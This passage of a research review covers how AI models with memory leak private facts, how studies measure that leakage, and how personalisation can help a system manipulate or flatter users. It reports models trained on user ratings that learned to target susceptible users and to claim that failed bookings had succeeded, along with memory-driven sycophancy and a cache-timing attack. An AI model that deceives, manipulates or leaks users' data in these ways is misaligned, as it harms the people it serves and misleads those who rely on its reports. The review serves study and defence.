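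Models were better at choosing which subject to share than which details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but leaked 14.3% of those it didn't need. Telling the model to be more careful reduced leaks but made it omit more of the necessary facts. Larger versions of Qwen3 performed better, up to a point, and letting a model reason before it answered reduced leaks with almost no loss of necessary facts. Adding irrelevant private facts to the memory steadily increased leaks, so the risk grows as an assistant stores more about its user.

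The labels cover only the clearest cases. On average, about 90 of the 147 facts per task were labelled, so nearly two-fifths of the fact-task pairs didn't affect the scores. The researchers deliberately left these out because people disagree about them, but such cases are common in everyday requests. The judge also counted a fact only if the message stated it completely and explicitly, so it missed hints that a recipient could have understood.

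Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* that many of the memories depend on one another. An affair might produce legal, financial and housing facts, and it may be hard to write a message that includes one without the others. This matters most for tests of whether storing facts in separate groups helps. It is less of a problem for the basic finding, because no such link explains disclosures such as telling an emergency room about a bonus.

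Agents that search company records show similar problems. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on essential information but withhold sensitive material it had also retrieved. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

### Memories that turn up in unrelated answers

An assistant can also misuse a memory when only the user sees the reply. For example, a vegetarian who asks for advice on a friend's diet may get suggestions that assume the friend is vegetarian too. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another.

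The benchmark has 500 samples, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 samples, some memories come from an unrelated domain and should not affect the answer. Another 200 test sycophancy, and the remaining 100 check whether a model still uses memories when they help. A search program generated many candidates and favoured those that made three models fail. The researchers tried the best candidates on three other models, and human reviewers then checked every sample for realism.

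Each of 18 models answered every cross-domain question three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure on that question. The median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Models often brought memories about education into answers to medical questions, and a phrase shared by the question and a memory was a common trigger.

The search looked for samples that cause failures, so the 53% rate is a poor estimate of how often they happen in ordinary use. When Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues swapped memories between samples at random, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The rates are more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the cross-domain samples, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 18% and 2%, so a model can avoid using most irrelevant memories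 without ignoring the useful ones.

When a model includes a memory about the user in an unrelated answer, nobody else sees it unless the user forwards the reply. The failure is still relevant to privacy, because the model may also include the memory in a letter it drafts for the user to send to someone else.

### How harmless training can weaken privacy

A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data may unknowingly make it worse at keeping information confidential. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful replies. In one, the assistant asked permission before looking in places such as the user's email or files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, which was appropriate for an office assistant. The researchers then trained copies of six models on one set of replies or the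 other.

PrivacyLens is a set of 493 scenarios in which an agent has to decide what to share. Models trained on the more independent replies lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy on it, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98.1%. Their average loss on CIMemories was 15%. Models trained to ask permission lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. The more independent models had apparently learned to use any information they could access.

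Ordinary datasets had a smaller effect. Training on conversations about people's feelings reduced the accuracy of two GPT models on PrivacyLens by 20% to 24%, and training on customer support chats reduced it by 17% to 19%. Even code that printed its internal variables for debugging caused a drop of 19% to 20%, while school maths problems caused almost none. After training on the emotional or support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2% and their general knowledge stayed about the same, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the drop in PrivacyLens accuracy.

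These findings raise a concern about per-user fine-tuning, because a person's own messages are likely to be emotional and full of private details. However, Goel, Emde and colleagues didn't train models on one person's data, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations cut GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Mixing the independent replies with the cautious ones in equal parts cut its loss from 98.1% to 65%, which is still severe.

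### Sorting the memories

One simple remedy changes only how the software presents memories to the model. The software groups them under headings such as "Health", "Employment" and "Housing" instead of giving the model one long list. Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort the memories into eleven fixed groups. In another version, the model could also add new groups, such as "Family".

On the cross-domain part of PersistBench, fixed groups reduced leakage in six of seven models, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Flexible groups reduced it in all seven, by an average of 8.8 points. For example, leakage in DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 69% to 55%. With flexible groups, failures to use helpful memories also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

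The gain is modest, since the average failure rate started at about 56%. Filtering memories by how closely they match the question cut that rate to 24.4%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Grouping works less well for a memory that belongs under two headings. For example, a day off for treatment concerns both health and employment, so the message to the employer could disclose the treatment. The samples also had at most 16 memories each, while a real profile may have hundreds.

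### Training a model to hold back

Training can address the model's judgement directly. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a method called SELFCI, in which a model learns from two modified versions of itself. The model first explains why a task requires certain facts and why it should leave others out. One copy, the "allow" teacher, then sees the reasons for sharing, while another, the "disallow" teacher, sees the reasons for withholding. Training pulls the original model towards both by minimising

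λ × D(π, π_allow) + (1 − λ) × D(π, π_disallow)

where π is the model's distribution over possible next tokens, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far it is from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the two. With the teachers held fixed, the best π is proportional to

π_allow^λ × π_disallow^(1 − λ)

so an option needs reasonable support from both teachers to do well.

Suppose there are three ways to continue the message to the employer, and λ is 0.5:

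| Continuation | "Allow" teacher | "Disallow" teacher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the date of the absence | 60% | 48% | 74% |
| Give the diagnosis | 38% | 2% | 12% |
| Say nothing useful | 2% | 50% | 14% |

Each teacher alone gives substantial probability to a bad option, but they agree on the date. The diagnosis still has a 12% chance of being disclosed in this invented example, so the method makes disclosure less likely but does not rule it out.

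The main evidence on memory comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Over 48 tasks from CIMemories, the untrained model leaked, at least once, about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with about 21% after ordinary reinforcement learning and under 5% with SELFCI. Most of the improvement probably didn't come from the model saying less, because on a separate set of test tasks its score for withholding private facts rose from 58% to 85%, while its score for including the needed ones fell by less than two points.

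Even so, the trained model got both right in only 55% of its responses to those tasks, up from 36%. Every fact in the training data was labelled as allowed or disallowed, unlike facts in real messages. The tests also covered only final replies, so they would have missed a private fact that an agent put in a search query or saved to memory.

### Removing memories before the model sees them

A system can also decide which memories the model may read at all. In Liu's design, each note m carries an audience A(m), which is the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The user always belongs to it. If V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, the software lets the model read m only if

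V ⊆ A(m)

Everyone present now must also have been present then. If the software can't determine who is present, it allows only public notes.

Suppose the user mentions being vegetarian in a group chat with two colleagues, Eva and Tom, but mentions a job search only in private. The assistant can use the diet when it later writes to Eva alone, but it can't use the job search with either colleague. If a restaurant joins the group chat, the assistant can't use the diet there either, because the restaurant wasn't present when the user mentioned it. Before the assistant could draw on its memory to ask for a vegetarian menu, the user would have to give it permission to share the diet with the restaurant.

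*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries, so a note drawn from several conversations gets only the audience those conversations share. If the system can't trace all the sources, it doesn't create the note. An attacker who plants a note can't widen its audience by naming a different audience in the text, but the note can still mislead people already in its audience.

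Liu tested the design on 10,000 invented histories with several participants. None of the 200,000 contexts assembled under the rule contained a forbidden note, whereas a search that ignored audiences put at least one into 82% of its contexts. The first result follows from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. The rule also made the search more useful, which was less predictable. In the hardest setting, the top five results contained 97% of the permitted notes that a question needed, compared with 67% for the unrestricted search, because other people's facts no longer took up places in the results.

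If a forbidden note never enters the model's context, the model can't copy it into the reply, however badly it behaves. Sorting and training can't guarantee this, because the model still reads the note, and an unusual request, an unlucky choice of words or a prompt injection may bring it out. Even a small chance of disclosure per message adds up over hundreds of messages. Filtering the finished reply doesn't give the same guarantee either, because the model has already read the note and may have acted on it.

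The guarantee holds only if the software identifies everyone correctly, the labels are right, and every route from memory to the model applies the rule. If the system mistakes one Tom for another, it will enforce the wrong decision.

The rule also covers only one of the five parameters, the recipient. If the user once told the personnel department about the illness, the rule allows the assistant to mention it again in a message to the same department about parking. The rule also allows the assistant to use every note when the user asks for a letter to the landlord, because no one but the user is present. To prevent the kind of leak that CIMemories measures, the system would have to treat the landlord as present before it started writing.

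### Agents that a team shares

Companies increasingly want one system of agents to serve a whole team. Such a system can disclose information both in the wrong context and to the wrong person during the same task. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning jobs or discharging a hospital patient. Each fact is labelled by whether the task needs it and which team members may see it. Arranging a meeting, for instance, requires knowing that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

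The researchers compared a single agent that sees everything with two arrangements in which each user has a separate agent. All messages go through a coordinator in the centralised arrangement, while the agents contact each other directly in the decentralised one. The researchers ran each scenario three times with eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and instructed all of them to protect privacy. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the models.

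| | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts shared | 19–50% | 13–58% | 9–48% |
| Hidden facts exposed to the wrong user | 100% by definition | 11–25% | 10–34% |
| Needed facts gathered | 91–99% | 55–87% | 45–69% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 62–83% | 34–71% | 39–71% |

The 100% figure for the single agent is an assumption rather than an observed leak. Gupta and colleagues treat everything it holds as exposed because all the users talk to it. Separate agents leaked less, but largely because they shared less information overall, including facts the task needed. Every combination of model and arrangement leaked something or missed a needed fact in at least 79.6% of runs, even though the researchers had designed the tasks so that a system could complete them without any violation.

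The models rarely shared facts unrelated to the task. When tested as the single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 0.2% of those facts, but 36% of private details attached to useful facts and 43% of facts that only seemed relevant. GPT-5 had the same difficulty with the financial aid office in CIMemories, and newer models evidently still have it.

When the decentralised agents had a shared memory as well as private ones, they gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the needed facts and sent one another fewer inappropriate facts. But they also wrote facts into the shared memory where the wrong colleagues' agents could read them. Overall exposure to the wrong user rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%. Labelling each note with its intended audience ought to block much of this, though the study did not test such labels.

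These percentages count information the agents gathered and passed on, some of which may not have appeared in the final answer. Human reviewers agreed with the relevance labels in 86.5% of cases and with the access labels in 80.6%, so some apparent violations are debatable.

### Bugs that mix up users

Leaks between users also happen in products that are meant to keep accounts separate. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see titles from other people's chat histories, and OpenAI took the service offline. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first message of a new conversation might have been visible to someone else. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

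OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connects programs to a fast data store. BestHub's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users' Data* explains that the fault occurred when the software cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer. The answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error, but if the leftover data had the expected form, the software accepted it as valid. A change OpenAI made that day greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

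A poor default setting can have the same result. Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), a security notice from May, describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The toolkit's chat memory stores messages under a conversation ID, and it used a default ID if the developer didn't set one. An application that relied on the default could expose one user's data to another. The corrected versions have no default, so an application that doesn't set an ID stops with an error.

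Reports from users are harder to judge. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a Linux user working in English reported receiving context in Chinese about an unrelated website, from a stranger's Mac session. The post gives a software version from July 2026 but no way to reproduce the problem. One such report is reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that Cursor leaked anything.

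These faults don't involve a model's judgement, so better training or a privacy instruction wouldn't have prevented them. The software would catch many such errors if, just before using a record, it checked that the record belongs to the person requesting it. Rules in the memory system about who may see what wouldn't have helped with the ChatGPT bug if the mix-up happened after the system had applied them.

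### Timing leaks from shared caches

A cache can reveal something about another user even if it never returns the wrong data. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it starts its reply. A provider can save work by storing the results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the reply start sooner.

If users share that cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and time the response. A fast start suggests that someone has recently sent the same text. Unlike the bugs above, this takes a deliberate attacker, and like membership inference, it can only confirm a guess. The guess usually has to match everything from the start of the prompt, so an attacker testing for "User is vegetarian" must also know the text before it. Network delays make the timing less reliable, and the attacker's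 own request may put the guess into the cache and spoil a second try.

Giving each user a separate cache prevents this but means repeating some work. A provider can reduce the repetition by sharing only the results for the developer's standing instructions, which are the same for everyone and come before any personal data. Liu explicitly excludes such side channels from the guarantee for audience labels, because the labels control what the model reads and do not affect how long it takes to answer.

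## Using a profile to manipulate its owner

An assistant that knows its user is looking for a job could use that knowledge to find vacancies or to sell the user an overpriced training course. Most people would call only the second use manipulation, but explaining exactly why is harder.

### What manipulation is

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such secrecy is common online because users rarely know why a system showed them something. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that a guilt trip is manipulative even if the target can see what is happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018)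 describes two other common accounts, which define manipulation either as trickery that leads to a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, or as pressure that falls short of force. The first doesn't cover nagging, and the second doesn't cover deception.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it gives the person a good reason. This account suits personalised systems, because a company can easily build software that selects whatever gets the most clicks, regardless of whether it gives the user a good reason to click.

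On one view, a system manipulates a user if it steers their beliefs or choices by whatever method works, regardless of whether that method gives them good reasons. Rational persuasion offers facts and arguments that the user can examine and reject. Tailoring that serves the user applies the profile to their own aims, such as finding vegetarian restaurants for a vegetarian, and needn't change their mind.

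*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates two kinds of harm. The process of manipulation is always harmful because it undermines the person's ability to reason. Manipulation may also lead to a harmful outcome, such as a bad purchase, but only if it succeeds and the result is against the person's interests.

### Three harder cases

Suppose an assistant knows that a user has medical appointments during the day, so when it recommends a course, it mentions that classes are in the evening. This is still ordinary persuasion, because the claim is true and the timetable is a good reason for this user to prefer the course. It becomes manipulation if the assistant leaves out that few graduates find work. A profile makes this kind of omission more effective, because it can show which drawback would put a particular user off.

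Now suppose an employer rejects the user's application and the assistant advertises the course that evening. The timing alone doesn't make the offer wrong, because someone who has just had bad news may want help. But if the system picks that evening because upset people buy with less thought, it is manipulating the user, even if the advertisement is entirely true. *Online Manipulation* (2019), also by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, cites a press investigation which reported that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state.

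The hardest case is a recommender that changes what people like. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the cooking videos an app suggests, or 30 clicks over 100 suggestions. The app could instead suggest videos about get-rich-quick schemes. If the user clicks on only 10% of the first 20 but develops a taste for the subject and clicks on 50% of the next 80, the total is 2 + 40 = 42 clicks. Software that maximises long-term clicks would therefore change the user's tastes.

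Many definitions of manipulation require intent, but this can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Klenk's account fits the case better because the company chose a method for its effect without checking whether users had reason to welcome the change. A change in taste isn't manipulation in itself, since recommenders also introduce people to music they come to love. The test is whether the system would have made the change regardless of its value to the user.

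### Why personal data might make influence stronger

The case for worrying about profiles starts from the idea that different arguments work on different people. If a profile predicts which argument will work on whom, a system can give each person the most effective one. The advantage over sending everyone the same message is

gain = E[max over m of e(m, P)] − max over m of E[e(m, P)]

where e(m, P) is the effect of message m on someone with profile P, and E is the average over all users.

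Suppose an advertisement about salary moves half of users 10 points towards buying a course and the other half 6 points, while one about job security does the reverse. Sending either one to everyone has an average effect of 8 points. Sending each person the more effective one raises the average to 10, a gain of 2. But if the profile identifies the right group only 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, and the gain shrinks to 0.4. Matching also adds almost nothing if a third advertisement works well on everybody.

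So the argument is valid, but only experiments can measure the size of the gain, which depends on how much people differ and how well the profile captures those differences.

### Debates with a model that knew its opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people had short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

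The table shows how much each condition changed the odds that a person would agree more with the opponent's side afterwards, compared with facing a human who had no personal data. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Baseline | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

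The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 has over people. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The odds were about 1.49 times as high with the data as without it (1.812/1.219).

The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, with a p-value of 0.07. The personal data may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive or made no difference, and 150 debates in each of the two conditions were too few to tell.

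### Larger trials and different kinds of data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The experiments tested three ways to personalise the models' replies. The first added the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it to the prompt. The second fine-tuned the model on conversations paired with the participants' opinions and nine demographic and political details. The third used the same information to train another model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

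Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. The average shift across conditions was 9.4 points, so personal data made the models about 5% more persuasive. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added more, 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

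Personal references can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK about a flood-defence budget for a fictional city. Participants read an expert recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The arguments were the same for everyone, but for some participants the assistant explained them through their job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant had a neutral tone, this tailoring meant that confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. When the tailored assistant also used praise and emojis, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. In all conditions, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, so the assistant influenced many decisions even without a profile.

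Information about a person's current state may be more useful for persuading them than facts about their background. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

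The sample was tiny. The chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions, so the experiment can't show whether the measurements or the instructions made the difference. Separating the two would have required a version with the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate.

### Influence over days and weeks

Most of these experiments tested a single conversation, while a real assistant may talk with the same user for years. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received answers from a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information.

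People felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more useful as the days passed, but personalisation made no detectable difference to either. It also didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions in a final test. The group whose chatbot had memory accepted plausible suggestions more often, and the number of personal facts they revealed grew faster from day to day. Both effects were small and came from exploratory analyses. The second is worth following up, because an assistant that draws out more personal information also builds a larger profile. These chatbots were giving advice and had no hidden goal, so the study provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation.

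Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an assistant with a hidden goal in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a full-featured assistant, which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some of the others used an ordinary assistant, then had a single conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

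Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The trial shows that long access to a user doesn't automatically give a company much influence over their politics. It didn't compare a personalised assistant with an unpersonalised one, so it can't show what the profile contributed.

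Shopping is different because a user who asks which course to take has already raised the subject. A company that wants to influence purchases wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up, so the result for basic income may greatly underestimate how much the company could influence them.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each trial used for comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three earlier experiments on political persuasion in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers, and the advantage was no longer significant. If a model is already persuasive, personalisation can look effective unless the same model is also tested without it. Such tests are still rare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly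 used personalisation.

Conversation also makes a profile less useful, because even a model with no stored data can answer an objection once someone explains it. A written message can't respond to its reader, which may be why personality-based messages did better than generic ones in an experiment that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues cite. But *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which personalisation achieved only modest gains over a well-written generic message.

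The kind of data probably matters as well. Age and party are weak guides to which argument will convince a person, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts worked well across their large sample, so personalisation had little left to gain. Visible tailoring may also make people suspicious. The assistant in the flood-defence study told people that it was basing its explanations on their background, while the one with heart-rate data did not mention its tailoring.

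The trials with 900 and 76,977 people have compatible results. The smaller trial's result is consistent with anything from no effect to a large effect, while the larger trial found a small effect and measured it precisely. That small effect is the best available estimate for political conversations. None of these trials tested an assistant that used years of private memories to sell something to a person in difficulty.

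### How a system learns whom to target

A model trained on approval or engagement can learn to manipulate users even if the company never instructs it to. Training makes replies that earned good ratings more likely in similar situations. If the situation includes a user's profile, the model can learn which replies earn good ratings from which kinds of people.

Suppose a manipulative reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 30 percentage points among susceptible users and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. A model that treats all users alike gains from manipulation only if

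0.3s > 0.1(1 − s)

where s is the share of susceptible users. That requires s to be above 25%. If only 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everyone would lower the average approval by 9.2 points, so training would discourage it. A model that can recognise those 2% gains 0.6 points by manipulating only them. The gain is small, but training still rewards it, and the other 98% of users have nothing to complain about.

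*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models on ratings from simulated users in settings that included therapy and travel booking. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because such replies earned better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, a model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

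The researchers had decided in advance how the susceptible users would react, so the experiment shows that training can produce targeting but doesn't measure how often this happens in products. A real case from April 2025 shows the first half of the process. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had contributed. The flattery was widespread, so people noticed within days. If it had appeared only for a few vulnerable users, it could have lasted much longer.

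Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that learned targeting has limits. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. Using it to choose replies raised one small chatbot's effect from about 6 points to 9, but giving such a model personal data added less than a point. However, their participants were ordinary adults discussing politics, and an average over all of them could hide a large effect on a small, vulnerable group.

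### Fraud that uses personal details

Personal details may help a fraudster more than a political campaigner, because they can serve as false proof of identity. An email about "your application" is unconvincing to most people, but the user in the running example might well trust a supposed recruiter who names the right job and suggests a vegetarian restaurant for the interview. The fraudster only has to seem genuine long enough to get a payment or a password, and doesn't need to change the user's opinions.

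Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested automated fraud of this kind on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Software searched for public information about each target and wrote a tailored email containing a link. About 54% of recipients clicked it, the same rate as for emails written by human experts, while ordinary phishing emails had a rate of 12%. The groups were small, and the tailored emails may also have been better written, so personal details may not account for the whole difference.

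Language models also make the research easier. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often use such facts in security questions, so the name could help a thief take over an account. A fraudster with a stolen profile wouldn't even need to search. Because an impostor may know private facts, the user's best protection is to check an unexpected request through a separate channel, such as the employer's published phone number.

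### Advertising inside assistants

By late 2026, advertising was part of some of the most widely used assistants. ChatGPT's ads can draw on memory. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to personalise ads on its social networks, though not at first in the EU or the UK.

When OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also said ads wouldn't appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. If the company keeps these promises, a user can recognise an ad and discount it. An answer that secretly favoured an advertiser would be harder to resist, as would a recommendation that an outside company had planted in the chatbot's memory.

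Keeping ads separate from answers doesn't prevent ads from appearing when a user is vulnerable. A system that learns from clicks which users respond to which ads may find that people respond to ads for courses just after a job rejection, even if nobody has created a category for disappointed job seekers. The advertiser, who receives only totals, wouldn't know about this pattern. OpenAI's rule about sensitive subjects would block an ad beside a conversation about depression, but perhaps not one beside a user's tenth request to rewrite a CV.

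### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply whether distorting the person's behaviour is the objective or the effect, so a company can't defend itself by saying that its model learned to manipulate people unprompted.

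Both bans also require that the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Selling an expensive course to someone without an income might meet that threshold, but selling a slightly overpriced lunch wouldn't. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which a test based on each person's loss may miss. Temporary distress isn't a listed vulnerability, so a regulator might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques and show how the system exploited the user's state.

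The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, and from showing profile-based ads to users they know are minors. These limits are easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation because nobody has to prove harm. But an advertising system can pick up a sensitive trait from harmless-looking behaviour, as the study of Facebook ads showed, and a job search isn't sensitive data under these rules. It is also less clear how far rules written for platforms that publish users' content apply to a private conversation with an assistant.

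### Disclosure and audits

Users who see a label such as "chosen using your memory" learn that the system used their profile, but not what it would have shown them otherwise. In the heart-rate experiment, participants rated the chatbot less persuasive after they learned about the sensors, but Wei and colleagues found no clear sign that participants' opinions moved less. Participants always learned about the sensors halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the result. Still, users who know that a system is adapting to them may not be able to tell which sentences it adapted.

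Auditors can look for the adaptation by comparing test users. They create accounts that are alike except for one fact, send the same requests from each and measure

Δ = Pr(offer | x, P with the fact) − Pr(offer | x, P without it)

Suppose the fact is a recent job rejection, and 30 of 200 accounts with it receive an ad for the expensive course, compared with 10 of 200 without it. The difference between 15% and 5% is too large to attribute to chance. A personalised system is supposed to treat people differently, so the auditors must then decide whether the ad serves the user. They could check whether the same accounts also see cheaper courses, and whether the ad appears more often when the user sounds upset.

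Such an audit can miss manipulation that its test profiles don't trigger. If a system manipulates 2% of users and the auditors try 50 random profiles, the chance of missing all the affected ones is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With 150 profiles it falls to 5%, but only if the invented histories contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Ordinary safety tests, which Luo and colleagues criticise for judging replies by one standard for all users, are even less likely to find the manipulation.

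Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people. Auditors therefore need to measure what users do as well as what the system writes.

The provider is best placed to test whether personalisation manipulates users. It could switch personalisation off for a random sample of users and compare their purchases, refunds and complaints with everyone else's. It should also compare the results for people in debt, in poor health or out of work, because an average over millions of satisfied customers could hide serious harm to a few thousand. Outsiders can't run this test without the company's cooperation, and a company that earns more from personalised users has little reason to cooperate.

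## How stored personal details distort a model's judgement

A user's profile can cause an assistant to misjudge a request even when the profile is accurate, no attacker is involved, and no company is trying to manipulate the user. The assistant may agree too readily with the user's beliefs or help with a request it should refuse.

Memory-induced sycophancy means deferring to a user's stored beliefs or self-image when the question calls for an objective answer. Suppose the vegetarian user once told the assistant that meat-free diets always make people healthier. Months later, the user asks in neutral words what the research shows, and the assistant describes only the favourable studies. The stored note accurately records what the user said, but it has no bearing on what the studies found. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, distinguishes it from ordinary sycophancy, which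 responds to an opinion in the current message. A user can therefore get a slanted answer even after wording the question neutrally.

Intent legitimation occurs when harmless memories make a harmful request look acceptable. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who had talked about hiking and later asked for dangerous instructions involving fire. An assistant without memory refused, but one with memory treated the request as a question about campfires and answered in detail. Intent legitimation differs from sycophancy in that it affects what an assistant will help with rather than what it presents as true or wise.

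### Agreeing with what the user once said

Each sycophancy sample in PersistBench combines a neutral question with memories that include a belief, an identity or a claim to expertise. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues found a median failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, and three models failed every sample.

A sample fails if any of its three answers is bad, so the failure rate for single answers is lower. If every sample were equally likely to cause a failure, a model that failed 97.8% of samples would fail on 72% of single answers, since 1 − (1 − 0.72)³ ≈ 0.978. If some samples were harder than others, the single-answer rate would be higher, so 72% is a minimum. The same calculation gives a minimum of 26% for GPT-5.2.

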